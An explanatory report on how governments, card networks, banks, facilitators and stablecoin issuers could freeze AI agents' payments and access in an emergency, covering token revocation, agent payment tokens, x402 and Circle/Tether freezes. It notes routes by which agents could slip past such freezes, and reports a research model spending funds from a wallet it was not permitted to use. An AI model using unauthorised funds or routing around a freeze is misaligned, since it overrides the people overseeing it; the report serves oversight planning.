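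The US government has begun to set expectations for how long tokens last and who revokes them. NIST (2026) published the final version of its guidance on protecting online identity and access tokens, written with CISA, on 15 September. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) had released a draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, for public comment the previous December.

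The guidance is mainly about token theft and forgery. In one of its examples, foreign hackers forged tokens with a stolen signing key, the secret an issuer uses to sign its tokens, and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. But several of its measures would also help to stop agents. It includes a one-hour limit on tokens, according to *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026), and describes ways for identity providers and other services to tell each other when they have revoked a token or ended a session.

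NIST and CISA acknowledge that system-wide revocation is not always possible for tokens that services can check without contacting a central server, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The fallback is to give these tokens a short lifetime. If every issuer refused to renew agents' tokens at noon and every token kept to the one-hour limit, every service would refuse them by one o'clock, even those that never received a notice. Legitimate agents would also need frequent renewals, so a fault at the issuer would stop their work.

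Cloud providers issue tokens and protect the signing keys, while their customers set access rules and review permissions. Providers and customers have to coordinate when they revoke access, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). This could be slow in an emergency if a provider waits for each customer's instructions, so they would need to agree beforehand on when the provider may act alone.

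The NIST guidance has two large gaps for this purpose. It mainly covers signed tokens, which leaves out the plain API keys that many scheduled jobs use, and it discusses AI agents only in general terms. Elsewhere, NIST has warned that API keys tend to grant overly broad access, and has pointed to credentials that work for only one service and that a thief can't easily use. In a submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) listed weak revocation among the governance failures behind many agent risks. It attributed these more to how organisations manage trust than to the technical design of tokens. Compliance with the NIST guidance is voluntary unless a policy or contract requires it.

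An issuer can also revoke tokens in bulk by retiring the key that signed them. Once services stop trusting that key, they refuse every token signed with it, even those that haven't expired. Today this would also log out people whose sign-ins rely on the same key, including people who only want to chat with a model. An issuer could avoid that by setting up a separate key for agents' tokens in advance and retiring only that key in an emergency. Each service would still accept unexpired agent tokens until it updated its list of trusted keys.

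## Card networks and the tokens issued to AI agents

Visa and Mastercard issue AI agents their own payment tokens, or substitute card numbers, which separates agents from people in roughly the way a dedicated signing key would. When a hotel receives a token, the network looks up the card it stands for and then asks the issuing bank to approve the payment. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay already work this way, and Visa operates tens of billions of tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*. The agent programmes tie each token to one agent as well as to a card.

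### How the two programmes issue tokens

Mastercard launched its programme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. Mastercard (2025) said it would register and verify agents before letting them pay, and that cardholders would control what an agent could buy. Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, explained how this would work at the checkout. Each registered agent has its own identity and pays with "agentic tokens". The purchase can carry data about what the customer asked for, including a spending limit and how long the permission lasts. The token fits the card fields on an ordinary checkout page, so a hotel can accept it without rebuilding its website. Mastercard planned to cover all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season, starting with customers of Citi and U.S. Bank.

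According to Visa's documentation, the company behind an agent in its Intelligent Commerce programme needs a Token Requestor ID, which identifies who asked for a token, and Visa must approve the company's integration before it handles live payments. The company must also enter its agent in Visa's agent registry, which Visa checks when the agent collects payment details. A large platform can hold its own ID, and a smaller one can go through an "agent enabler", a company that requests tokens for many agents under a single ID.

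In both programmes, the agent platform or its enabler requests the token and the network issues it. In Visa's programme, the issuing bank can first require the cardholder to prove their identity, for example with a one-time code. The cardholder can set spending limits and choose which kinds of merchant the agent may use, according to VentureBeat.

Visa also has a standard, the Trusted Agent Protocol, for the agent's dealings with the merchant. The agent digitally signs each request it sends to the hotel's website, and the hotel checks the signature with the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. VentureBeat reported that each approved agent has its own key, which the hotel can look up in Visa's registry of approved agents. The signature helps the hotel decide whether to deal with the agent, but a hotel that ignores it can still take the payment.

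### Freezing the Lisbon booking

Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) lists the steps of a purchase in order. Suppose the traveller from the earlier example books the Lisbon room through a travel site whose agent uses Visa's system.

The traveller adds a card, and the agent asks Visa for a token. Visa marks the token as pending until the traveller confirms their identity. The traveller then asks for two nights for no more than 300 euros and approves the request with a passkey, a credential kept on a phone or computer and unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The agent sends Visa a "purchase intent" with an amount above which the payment should fail and a time when the permission ends, perhaps 300 euros and 18:00 on Friday. Visa replies with an instruction ID.

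The agent now shows the traveller some hotels, and the traveller picks one and chooses a card. The agent waits until this point to ask Visa for the payment details, quoting the instruction ID. Visa returns the token, its expiry date and a cryptogram, a code that helps prove the token's use is genuine. The agent submits these to the hotel, the hotel's bank passes them to Visa, and the traveller's bank approves the payment. The agent then reports to Visa that the purchase is complete.

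| Point in the booking | Who could stop it | Effect of a stop at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the card | Travel site; Visa; issuing bank | The agent never gets a token |
| Sending the purchase intent | Travel site; Visa | The agent gets no instruction ID |
| Collecting the payment details | Travel site; Visa | The agent has permission to buy but nothing to pay with |
| Submitting them to the hotel | Travel site; hotel | The agent can try another hotel |
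| Approving the payment | Visa; issuing bank | The payment fails, even if the agent already holds the details |
| After approval | Hotel, by cancelling and refunding | A frozen token no longer prevents the booking |

Removing an agent from Visa's registry would not stop a payment if the registry check has already happened. For example, the agent could collect the details at 14:00, be removed from the registry at 14:01 and still pay at 14:02. To stop that payment, Visa or the bank would have to suspend the token or decline the request. A freeze at the approval step works both before and after the registry check, and it doesn't depend on the travel site's cooperation.

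The traveller has less control than the table might suggest. Under Visa's guide, a customer who changes their mind tells the agent, and the agent sends the cancellation to Visa. That works for an ordinary change of mind, but a malfunctioning agent might not pass the message on. Mastercard's version has a safer route, according to the payments company Eco, because the user can end an agent's session from their bank's app. In Eco's example, the session is also limited to 200 dollars, two hours and clothing shops.

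### One token or all of them

Banks already suspend tokens every day, mostly because customers lose their phones. Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management* describes the procedure. The customer calls the bank and gives the last four digits of the card, an employee searches for the tokens attached to it, and the bank sends Mastercard the reference of the token it wants to suspend. If the phone turns up, the bank can reactivate the token.

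Suspending a token suits an emergency involving agents in one respect, because it is reversible and does not block the card. Enfuce, which processes cards for banks, says an operation on one token does not affect the card or its other tokens, and StraitsX's *Token Lifecycle* describes the same behaviour for Visa tokens. A bank could therefore freeze an AI travel agent's token and leave the customer's phone wallet working.

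Deleting a token needs more care because Mastercard's deletion request has a setting that removes the token from the customer's device but leaves it active on Mastercard's system. A bank that chose this setting by mistake would see the token disappear from the app and might assume that the token could no longer be used for payments.

The procedure is also slow when there are many tokens to suspend. Banks that use SoFi Tech Solutions' *Token Lifecycle Management* suspend Mastercard tokens "one at a time". If a bank had to suspend one agent token on each of two million cards and could send 100 requests a second, it would need about five and a half hours, plus the time to search for the tokens. Thousands of other banks would have to do the same.

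Leaving the tokens as they are and declining the payments would be much quicker. Mastercard promised in 2025 that everyone involved in a payment, including the issuing bank, would be able to recognise a transaction made by an agent. If that works as described, a bank could add one rule that declines all such payments and remove it when the emergency ends. Visa also has a suitable label, because an enabler that registers a company to receive tokens must record the company's type as "AI_AGENT".

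A network could in principle apply the same rule for every bank at once, or only to one agent platform. Mastercard's product documentation, quoted by PPC Land, states that "only registered agents can transact", so cancelling a platform's registration should stop its transactions. Visa could refuse a platform's Token Requestor ID or remove its agents from the registry. But neither company's public developer documentation describes a command for suspending all of one platform's tokens or specifies how long that would take. The networks may well have such a command internally, since they must handle large-scale fraud.

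Speed is a little easier to estimate for a single token. Enfuce says that changes appear in the customer's wallet in real time, though that doesn't show that the next payment will fail. But the network has to look up the token for each payment, so a suspended token should stop working almost at once, without the wait for expiry that some access tokens may require.

If Visa blocked an enabler's ID because one customer had a dangerous agent, it would also block the enabler's other customers. Visa could probably block only that customer, because it requires the enabler to send a second identifier, for the customer, with every call. But this depends on the enabler labelling its customers correctly, and in an emergency the enabler itself might be under suspicion.

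### Signed permissions and the commerce protocols

Google has also written rules for agents' purchases. Its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open specification for recording what a user has allowed an agent to buy. It uses mandates, which are records digitally signed so that any later tampering can be detected. A checkout mandate, which the agent shares with the merchant, covers the goods and terms, and a payment mandate covers the payment. Each has an open stage, which sets the user's limits before the agent has chosen anything, and a closed stage for the final purchase.

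In 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, which puts the user's identity, the instructions and the resulting transaction into one tamper-resistant record. The user has to confirm with a fingerprint or similar check before the agent can buy, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards. PPC Land reported that Mastercard designed Verifiable Intent to fit AP2 and the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google standard launched in January 2026 for purchases across different shops.

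In an emergency, it matters how long a signed permission lasts. When the user is present and approves the final purchase, the signature is valid for about 15 minutes, according to the copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. When the agent acts alone, it is valid for between 24 hours and 30 days. If the traveller signs on Monday for any suitable room at up to 300 euros, and a government orders agents to stop on Wednesday, the signature can still be mathematically valid on Thursday. The hotel will find nothing wrong with it unless it checks a list of withdrawn permissions. To stop the payment, the bank or network still has to decline it.

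So a mandate is mainly evidence. It helps settle a dispute about whether the customer wanted the room, and it lets a merchant refuse a purchase outside the agreed limits. It also limits how much a faulty agent can spend before anyone notices the fault. But the user sets those limits without knowing about an emergency that begins two days later.

OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which lets an agent place an order with a merchant and pass on the means of payment. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout used it with a Stripe credential called a Shared Payment Token. Each token worked with only one merchant, according to Eco. Before a purchase reached the card network, OpenAI could stop sending the order or Stripe could presumably refuse the token. Stripe could not stop purchases made through other processors.

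These protocols were still optional for merchants in 2026. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* puts ACP and the Universal Commerce Protocol in the most advanced of its three levels of preparation. Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect works with several protocols and with other networks' cards. The Paypers reported that it was in a pilot with selected partners, with wider availability expected during 2026.

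An agent locked out of one protocol could switch to another, but its card payments would still need approval from a card network or the issuing bank. That approval step is therefore the best place to freeze card payments, whichever protocol the agent uses. A freeze there wouldn't stop stablecoin payments, which don't need a card, or bank transfers such as India's UPI and Brazil's PIX, which are among AP2's planned extensions. Freezing bank transfers would need the cooperation of the banks and whoever runs the transfer system.

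### Agents that use an ordinary card number

All of these controls depend on the agent paying with a token that identifies it. An agent that can operate a browser can instead type the traveller's real card number into the hotel's checkout page, as the traveller would.

Mastercard's guide tells merchants to test their checkouts with browser agents such as Atlas and Comet, and with AI models that fill in forms by operating a computer. At the basic level of preparation, an agent should be able to place and pay for an order. Merchants check the agent's signature only at the next level, so a shop at the basic level can sell to agents without knowing which of its customers are agents.

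If an agent enters a traveller's ordinary card number on a hotel's website, the payment request may look just like one from the traveller. An agentic token also goes into ordinary card fields, but its number lets the network recognise the agent. Without a token, the hotel might notice a browser behaving oddly and the bank might notice an unusual purchase, but neither has a label that identifies payments made by agents. If the bank blocks the card, the traveller can't buy groceries with it either.

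An agent can also pay with a saved card, without using a token issued to it. If the agent signs in to a traveller's hotel account and clicks "pay with card ending 4821", the hotel charges a card it has stored. The hotel may have its own token for that card, but the token identifies the hotel, not the agent. Freezing every token issued to an agent platform would not block these payments until somebody also revoked the agent's access to the account.

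Freezing agents' tokens without warning could make their other payments harder to stop. Users whose agents suddenly couldn't pay might give them a card number to finish the job, and an agent that already had the number might use it without being asked. This is a reason to combine a payment freeze with measures at the agent platform, which can see the agent filling in a payment form if the platform hosts the browser.

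Nobody can tell from public data how large the gap is. When Visa (2025) launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, it cited a 4,700% increase in AI-driven traffic to US retail websites, but this counts visits, most of which may not have led to a purchase. There is no known reliable figure for the number or value of payments that agents make, with or without tokens. The card companies have an interest in presenting the market as large and growing quickly, so any estimate from them would need a clear definition of an agent payment.

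### The suspension in Russia, March 2022

The nearest precedent for a freeze across a card network is Visa and Mastercard's suspension of operations in Russia, which both companies announced on 5 March 2022, nine days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had provided about 4% of each company's net revenue in 2021, according to Mccrank (2022, *Ukraine*).

Visa's cutoff took effect days after the announcement. Visa (2022) said it would work with clients "effective immediately" to end all transactions "over the coming days", and promised more information later in a bulletin to banks the same day. On Sunday it set the cutoff for 12:01 a.m. on 10 March, then postponed it to 11 March, according to Interfax's *Visa extends Russian cards' operation abroad for 1 day, until March 11* (2022). Customers had between five and six days from the first announcement. Fortune (2022)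 reported 10 March as the date for both networks.

Five days would be far too long if agents were causing damage by the minute, but the delay is little evidence of how fast the networks can act, because both companies chose a gradual withdrawal. Mastercard had already blocked several financial institutions from its network to comply with sanctions. The networks did not have to identify suspicious Russian payments one by one, because a card number identifies the bank that issued it. A Token Requestor ID could identify an agent platform's payments in the same way.

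After the suspension, cards from Russian banks stopped working in other countries and in foreign online shops, and foreign cards stopped working in Russia. Inside Russia, people kept paying with Visa and Mastercard cards, because Russia's National Payment Card System, not Visa or Mastercard, had processed domestic payments since 2015.

Mastercard (2022) announced that its network would stop supporting Russian banks' cards wherever customers used them. The next day it had to clarify that Russian rules required domestic payments to go over the central bank's switch, the system that routes payments between banks. Mastercard would be unable to block these payments once the suspension was complete. PYMNTS's *Russia's Payments System Gets Around Mastercard, Visa Departure* described the same arrangement later that month.

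The freeze also did not block every way of using the same card. In late February, before the two companies withdrew, the operator of the domestic system said that cards from sanctioned banks would probably stop working in Apple Pay and Google Pay but that customers could still pay with the cards themselves, according to Interfax's *NPCS to ensure sanctioned banks' Mastercard, Visa cards continue working in Russia*. An agent that lost its token and used the card number behind it instead would be doing much the same as those customers.

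Banks outside the network's control could also override the expiry dates. The Bank of Russia's *All payment cards issued by Russian banks continue to operate as normal* (2022) told customers that their cards would work in Russia until the printed date and that many banks were extending it. Alfa-Bank extended all its Visa and Mastercard cards to December 2028 without replacing them (TASS, *Alfa-Bank extends all their Visa, MasterCard cards until end of 2028*). The expiry dates did not end access because the banks and payment system that enforced them wanted the cards to keep working.

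## Crypto wallets held by agents and the power of issuers to freeze them

Banks and card networks can stop an agent's card payments because they must approve each one. A crypto payment doesn't need their approval, because the payer sends a signed transfer to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, and those computers carry it out if the signature is valid. But nearly all the crypto payments that researchers have traced to agents are in stablecoins, and the companies behind the two largest, Circle and Tether, can stop any address from moving their coins.

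### Who holds the agent's keys

A blockchain address works like an account number, and anyone can create one in seconds for free. Each address has a private key, a secret number used to sign transfers out of it. A wallet is the software that stores the key and signs with it. In an emergency, who runs the wallet matters most.

Some companies keep the keys to the wallets their customers' agents use. Suppose the traveller in the Lisbon example gives an agent 300 dollars in USDC, Circle's stablecoin, through such a company. When the agent wants to pay, its harness sends the company a request. The company signs the transfer only if it fits the traveller's rules, such as a daily limit or a list of permitted recipients. According to Solana Compass, in August 2026 Ramp, which manages companies' spending, opened agent wallets on the Solana blockchain to more than 70,000 business customers, letting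 their agents spend USDC from company budgets.

A company that keeps the keys can stop all of its customers' agents from paying by refusing to sign their transactions. The crypto exchange Coinbase already reserves the right to suspend accounts and the sending of crypto, according to *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026), a white paper for businesses. Companies that run agent wallets often top them up from one central treasury (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, 2026), so they could also stop sending the wallets new money. People could still use chat during either measure.

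Other agents hold the key in their own software, perhaps in a file on the traveller's laptop, and sign transfers without anyone's approval. No company issued the key, so no company can revoke it as Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens. Anyone who copies the key can use it for as long as the address holds money. The traveller's best remedy is to move the money to a new address before the agent spends it. An agent may also find keys that belong to other people. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its research models had spent test-network funds from a wallet it had no permission to use, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

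### An x402 payment, step by step

The most widely used system for agents' crypto payments is x402, an open protocol from Coinbase and Cloudflare. According to Visa, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, now maintains it. The protocol is named after "402 Payment Required", a web response code reserved for payments but rarely used. Agents mostly use x402 to make small purchases from other programs, such as data or computing time.

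Suppose the travel agent wants a table of past room prices in Lisbon, which a data company sells for one cent. The documentation of Sei, a blockchain that supports x402, gives the order of events:

1. The harness requests the table from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and the payment details, such as the price and the coin it accepts.
3. The harness gets a signed authorisation to move one cent from the agent's address to the seller's, and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
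4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks x402 payments and submits them to the blockchain.
5. If the facilitator confirms that the payment is valid, the server sends the table.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the transfer and pays the blockchain's fee, and the cent moves.

No person approves anything along the way. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that this leaves no obvious place for a confirmation step or a hold.

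Several companies could still refuse. The wallet company, if there is one, could decline to sign at step 3, and the seller could ignore requests from agents. The facilitator could refuse at step 4 or step 6. A refusal at step 6 would come after the agent had received the table, so the seller would lose a cent, but the cutoff would prevent the next purchase.

Facilitators are the most promising place to stop x402, because a few of them handle most of the payments. In mid-May 2026 Coinbase's facilitator had 32.7% of the volume, Dexter's 24.7% and PayAI's 13.5%, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). Ling and colleagues measured two blockchains separately and found even more concentration. The largest facilitator on Base, which Coinbase runs, relayed 63.54% of payments, and the largest on Solana relayed 67.72%. Sellers use one Coinbase command to verify a payment and another to settle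 it, and Coinbase could refuse either. Avalanche's *The Facilitator Role* lists whitelisting merchants among facilitators' tasks, so they already have some experience of choosing whom to serve.

If the three largest facilitators stopped processing payments, about seven in ten x402 payments would fail. But Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base, so a seller could switch to a smaller one. Sellers can also verify and settle payments themselves, though Sei's documentation recommends a facilitator as the easier and safer choice. The stoppage would therefore probably work well for the first few hours and then weaken as sellers changed their settings.

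### How much agents spend through x402

Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026, worth about $52.7 million in total, or 26 cents each on average. Much of that money was not spent on purchases. After Hodge removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained.

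Agents accounted for only part of that remainder, since any programmer can write an ordinary script that pays through x402. Hodge estimated that 0.6% to 7.5% looked like agents' spending, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. The estimate treats any address that repeatedly pays the same price as a script, which is debatable because, as Hodge acknowledges, many real agents may buy from a single service in this way.

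Ling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by tracing the source and destination of the money in 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of wallets linked by a common source of funds or by unusually similar addresses. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in the main x402 catalogue, though some of the rest may have gone to genuine sellers that the catalogue leaves out. Inflating the count costs the payer almost nothing because facilitators pay the blockchain fees, which came to about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments.

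The pace of payments was still high in the autumn of 2026. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* reported 66.3 million payments over 90 days, based on figures from the data company Token Terminal. In the busiest week of the year, the average payment was about four cents. Stopping x402 in an emergency would therefore do little economic damage at present, but it would also prevent little spending. The published figures leave out agents' ordinary stablecoin transfers, which could be much larger but which nobody appears to have counted.

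USDC made up 99.6% by value of the x402 payments Hodge examined. One company, Circle, issues USDC, so its power to freeze addresses looks like a convenient way to cut off these payments.

### How Circle and Tether freeze an address

A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain that records how many coins each address holds. The issuer freezes an address by instructing the program to mark it. An address that Circle has marked can neither send nor receive USDC, according to the crypto news site The Defiant. The program for USDT, Tether's coin, has functions to mark an address, remove the mark and destroy the coins held there, according to the security company BlockSec.

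An issuer can freeze an agent's stablecoins even when the agent holds its own key. The agent can still sign a transfer, but the stablecoin's program rejects it. For this reason, *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* warns businesses that keeping their own keys does not protect them from a freeze. If an agent is running on a stranger's laptop, an issuer freeze may be the only way for an outsider to block its USDC directly.

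Circle and Tether have different policies on freezing coins. Circle says it acts only when the law compels it. New York prosecutors complained to US senators that Circle had turned down law enforcement requests made without a court order, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Tether reserves the right to freeze coins where the law or its own risk controls require it, and it often acts at the request of the police. It doesn't need a court order to freeze an address, but the authorities usually need one before Tether destroys the coins and issues them replacements, according to BlockSec.

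These policies produce very different totals. Circle froze about 372 addresses, holding roughly $109 million, between the launch of USDC and early 2026, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*. BlockSec put Tether's freezes on the Ethereum and Tron blockchains at $1.26 billion in 2025 alone. Even Tether does not freeze every address with a known bad owner. ICIJ reported that wallets belonging to Huione, a group that the US Treasury accused of laundering billions of dollars, kept moving huge sums in USDT while US authorities were trying to cut the group off from the financial system.

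A freeze applies to one issuer's coin. If Circle froze the address of the traveller's agent, the agent could still use any USDT or other crypto there. Some stablecoins have no issuing company. A program creates these decentralised coins when people deposit other crypto as backing, and there may be nobody with the power to freeze an address. If the backing included USDC, Circle could freeze it, but that would hurt everyone who held the decentralised coin.

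An agent holding a coin other than USDC would have trouble spending it through x402 today, because nearly every seller in Hodge's catalogue asks for USDC. The protocol lets sellers accept other tokens by choosing a different payment method, according to the documentation of Fireblocks, a company that provides crypto wallets to businesses. Sellers might do so if Circle started freezing their customers' wallets.

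A freeze also doesn't work once the agent has exchanged its coins. If the agent swaps its USDC for ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain, the USDC belongs to whoever took the other side of the trade. Circle could freeze those coins, but that would penalize the new owner instead of the agent.

### Forty-four minutes at Tether

A stablecoin transfer takes seconds, so an issuer must act quickly to freeze money that is moving. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals An Analytical Report* (2025) found a significant lag between the start of a Tether freeze and when it took effect on the blockchain. AMLBot sells crypto-tracing tools and so has an interest in the subject, but the lag results from how Tether controls its program.

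Tether freezes addresses through a wallet that needs signatures from more than one person, which protects its customers if a thief steals one of the keys. On Tron, one signer submits the request and a second confirms it. BlockSec reports that the gap has sometimes been as long as 44 minutes. The owner of the address can move the money until the second signer confirms the request.

Tether's request to freeze a wallet becomes public on the blockchain as soon as the first signer submits it. This can warn the target many minutes before the freeze, and a program watching the blockchain could respond in seconds. By contrast, an agent whose access token has been revoked usually finds out only when a service refuses it. Tether could avoid warning the target by collecting both signatures privately and submitting them together.

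The freeze takes effect very soon after the second signature, because the mark is in the same program that processes the transfers. There is no stored copy of the permissions to update, unlike with the gateways that Liu, Yu and Zhang tested.

### The Drift Protocol theft of April 2026

The delay can be much longer when the issuer waits for a court. On 1 April 2026 hackers stole a reported $270 million to $295 million from Drift Protocol, a crypto trading platform on Solana that is unrelated to the Drift chat agent. Investigators attributed the theft to North Korea. The hackers had spent months gaining the staff's trust by posing as a trading firm, according to Fortune (2026).

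The hackers converted the stolen money from many cryptocurrencies into USDC, which Circle could freeze, and moved it from Solana to Ethereum through Circle's own service for transferring USDC between blockchains. According to The Defiant's *Should Circle Have Frozen the Drift Exploit Funds?*, about $232 million went through that service in more than 100 transfers over six hours, during US business hours. A security researcher quoted by Unchained found that the hackers held the USDC for one to three hours before converting it again.

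Circle did not freeze any of the money stolen from Drift. Smaller companies froze some of the stolen assets, so the hackers got away with about $230 million of the $295 million that Drift lost, according to DL News (2026). Former customers have filed a class action claiming that Circle knowingly let the attackers use its services when it could have frozen the money.

Circle defended itself by saying that it can freeze coins only under a legal order and that the real problem is how slowly the legal system issues one (Okoth, 2026, *Circle Explains Why It Didn’t Freeze Stolen USDC*). Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, confirmed the same month that Circle would not freeze even stolen USDC without a court order.

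An hour would have been enough for the technical part of a freeze. It might also have been enough to get a court order, since the judge in Utah blocked DigiCert's revocation about an hour after Alegeus asked. But Alegeus knew from a notice what was going to happen and who was responsible. Drift would have had to trace the money through several wallets and find a judge while the theft was still going on.

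Issuers have good reason not to act on their own judgement, because a mistaken freeze locks people out of their money, possibly with no quick way to appeal. But court orders don't prevent such mistakes. In March 2026 Circle froze 16 wallets that businesses were using for their daily payments, in response to a sealed civil lawsuit in New York. One address belonged to a bridge, a program that moves coins between blockchains for many users. AMLBot argues that a manual check would have caught this, and that the investigators, Circle and the court all seem to have missed it.

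A second freeze did similar harm. Zama runs a service that hides its users' balances by pooling their USDC in one program. When Circle froze the program's address to comply with an order in a civil case, it locked up $12.6 million of the users' money, according to The Defiant. A wallet company that pooled its customers' money at one address would expose all its users, including agents, to the same problem.

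### The GENIUS Act

US law now requires stablecoin issuers to have the freezing power that Circle did not use. The GENIUS Act, signed on 18 July 2025, requires US issuers to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful court order, according to AMLBot. Circle and Tether had built this ability into their coins years earlier. The act prevents US issuers from launching a coin without it or removing it to attract customers who dislike freezes.

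By this account, Circle must be able to obey an order to freeze addresses, but it doesn't have to look for dangerous addresses or freeze them before a court has ruled. The duty would therefore not have changed what happened to Drift's money unless somebody had obtained an order during those hours. In an emergency involving agents, the government would also have to obtain an order, and it would first have to know which addresses to put in it.

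### A mass freeze needs a list of agents' addresses

Nobody can get this list from the blockchain, because an agent and an ordinary script leave the same record there, as Hodge notes. The record doesn't even identify a payment as x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a public register of agents called ERC-8004, explains that the harness and the seller's server communicate over the web, so the blockchain shows only an authorised transfer of USDC. Owners can declare in such a register that an address belongs to their agent, but most don't, and the owner of a dangerous agent would have even less reason to.

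The usual methods for finding suspicious addresses wouldn't help much either. Monitoring systems look for large sums or an unusual number of payments. Hodge points out that agents make payments too small to reach almost any value threshold, but so many of them that they exceed almost every threshold for number, so the systems would miss them or raise far too many alarms.

An issuer could instead freeze every address that has ever paid through a known facilitator. On Base alone, Ling and colleagues found 491,587 such addresses, about 1,300 times as many as Circle had ever frozen. The freeze would also hit scripts, test wallets and any other savings people keep at those addresses, and it would miss every agent that pays without x402. Tether's freeze function accepts one address at a time, and each request needs two signatures.

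Owners could also replace addresses faster than an issuer could freeze them. If Circle froze the agent's address at 14:00, the traveller could create a new one at 14:01, send it another 300 dollars and let the agent continue. The original 300 dollars would stay frozen, but Circle would have to freeze each new address as well.

The treasuries of wallet companies are a better target. If one company tops up 10,000 agents from a single address, Circle could stop the top-ups by freezing that address, without knowing anything about the agents. The agents could still spend what they already had. The freeze would also block any other customers of the company who shared the treasury, as the Zama freeze blocked Zama's users.

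Circle could also delay agents' payments without freezing their wallets. According to the company, its Gateway service checks x402 payments and settles them in batches. Circle could hold back the batches from agents' wallets, or all batches, and release them after the emergency. This would affect only sellers who use Gateway.

| Who acts | What they need to know | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
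| Wallet companies refuse to sign | Which of their own wallets belong to agents | Agents that hold their own keys |
| Facilitators refuse to settle | Nothing about the payer | Sellers that settle payments themselves; transfers outside x402 |
| Issuer freezes agents' addresses | Every agent's address | New addresses; other coins; money already exchanged |
| Issuer freezes wallet companies' treasuries | One or a few addresses per company | Money already in agents' wallets; agents with other funding |

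Issuers could therefore stop a particular agent from spending, but it is very doubtful that they could stop agents in general. Wallet companies and facilitators could stop far more agents, without needing a list from anyone else. Unlike Circle, they may not have to wait for a court, provided their contracts allow them to refuse.

An issuer freeze is most useful when an agent has taken a large sum and investigators have traced it to a few addresses. Even then, somebody has to persuade the issuer to act before the agent exchanges the coins. If an agent running on a laptop holds 20 dollars in USDC, nobody is likely to go to court over it, and the quickest way to stop it spending is for its owner to move the money.

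## Two government blocking orders: Tornado Cash and Canada's 2022 account freezes

Circle waits for a legal order before it freezes anyone's coins, and governments can give such an order to thousands of companies at once. The US Treasury does this by adding a name to its sanctions list. In August 2022 it listed Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that nobody could switch off. Six months earlier, Canada had ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part in illegal protests, though the order itself did not name them.

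### How the US sanctions list works

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), an agency of the US Treasury, keeps a list of people, companies and other entities that Americans may not deal with. Much of OFAC's power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can use the act to block property in which a foreign country or person has an interest.

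According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), as soon as a party is listed, Americans anywhere and anyone else in the United States must freeze any of its property they hold and report it to OFAC. They also may not send the party money, goods or services, or accept any from it. The ban covers payments that only pass through the United States.

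The ban also covers companies that are at least half owned, in total, by listed parties. If one listed person owns 30% of a hotel company and another owns 25%, American banks must block the company even though it is not itself listed. OFAC can license particular dealings or whole categories of them, and a listed party can ask OFAC to take it off the list.

A criminal conviction for breaking these rules requires proof that the person acted wilfully, but OFAC can impose a civil penalty even if a company did not know it was dealing with a listed party. The maximum civil penalty is more than 300,000 dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so companies have a strong incentive to refuse doubtful payments.

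### Screening names and wallet addresses

To avoid dealing with listed parties, banks use software that compares the names of their customers, and of the people those customers pay, with the names on the list. The software allows for different spellings, so it flags many innocent people with similar names. An employee then compares details such as dates of birth and nationalities to decide whether each match is real.

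OFAC also publishes crypto wallet addresses for some listed parties. A company can check for exact matches without worrying about spelling, but a listed party can switch to a new address. OFAC has therefore advised that an unlisted address may also carry a sanctions risk if it shares a wallet with a listed one, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022). It suggests that crypto companies consider tools that trace payments and group addresses by their likely owner. These tools find more of a listed party's addresses, but their results are estimates, so they can also wrongly flag other people's addresses.

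Under anti-money-laundering rules, a bank has to identify its customers, watch for unusual payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities, but it can often leave the account open while they investigate. A sanctions match, by contrast, requires the bank to block the payment whether or not it looks suspicious. For AI agents, this means a match on an identifier would block even a one-cent payment that no monitoring system would flag.

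A listing applies as soon as OFAC announces it, unless OFAC also licenses a period for winding down existing business. How quickly a company complies depends on how often it updates its copy of the list. If a bank loads a new copy every night and OFAC lists a customer at 10:00, the bank may keep serving that customer until that night and be liable for the payments. A gateway that keeps using a stored copy of an agent's permissions has a similar delay.

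### Listing a program that nobody controls

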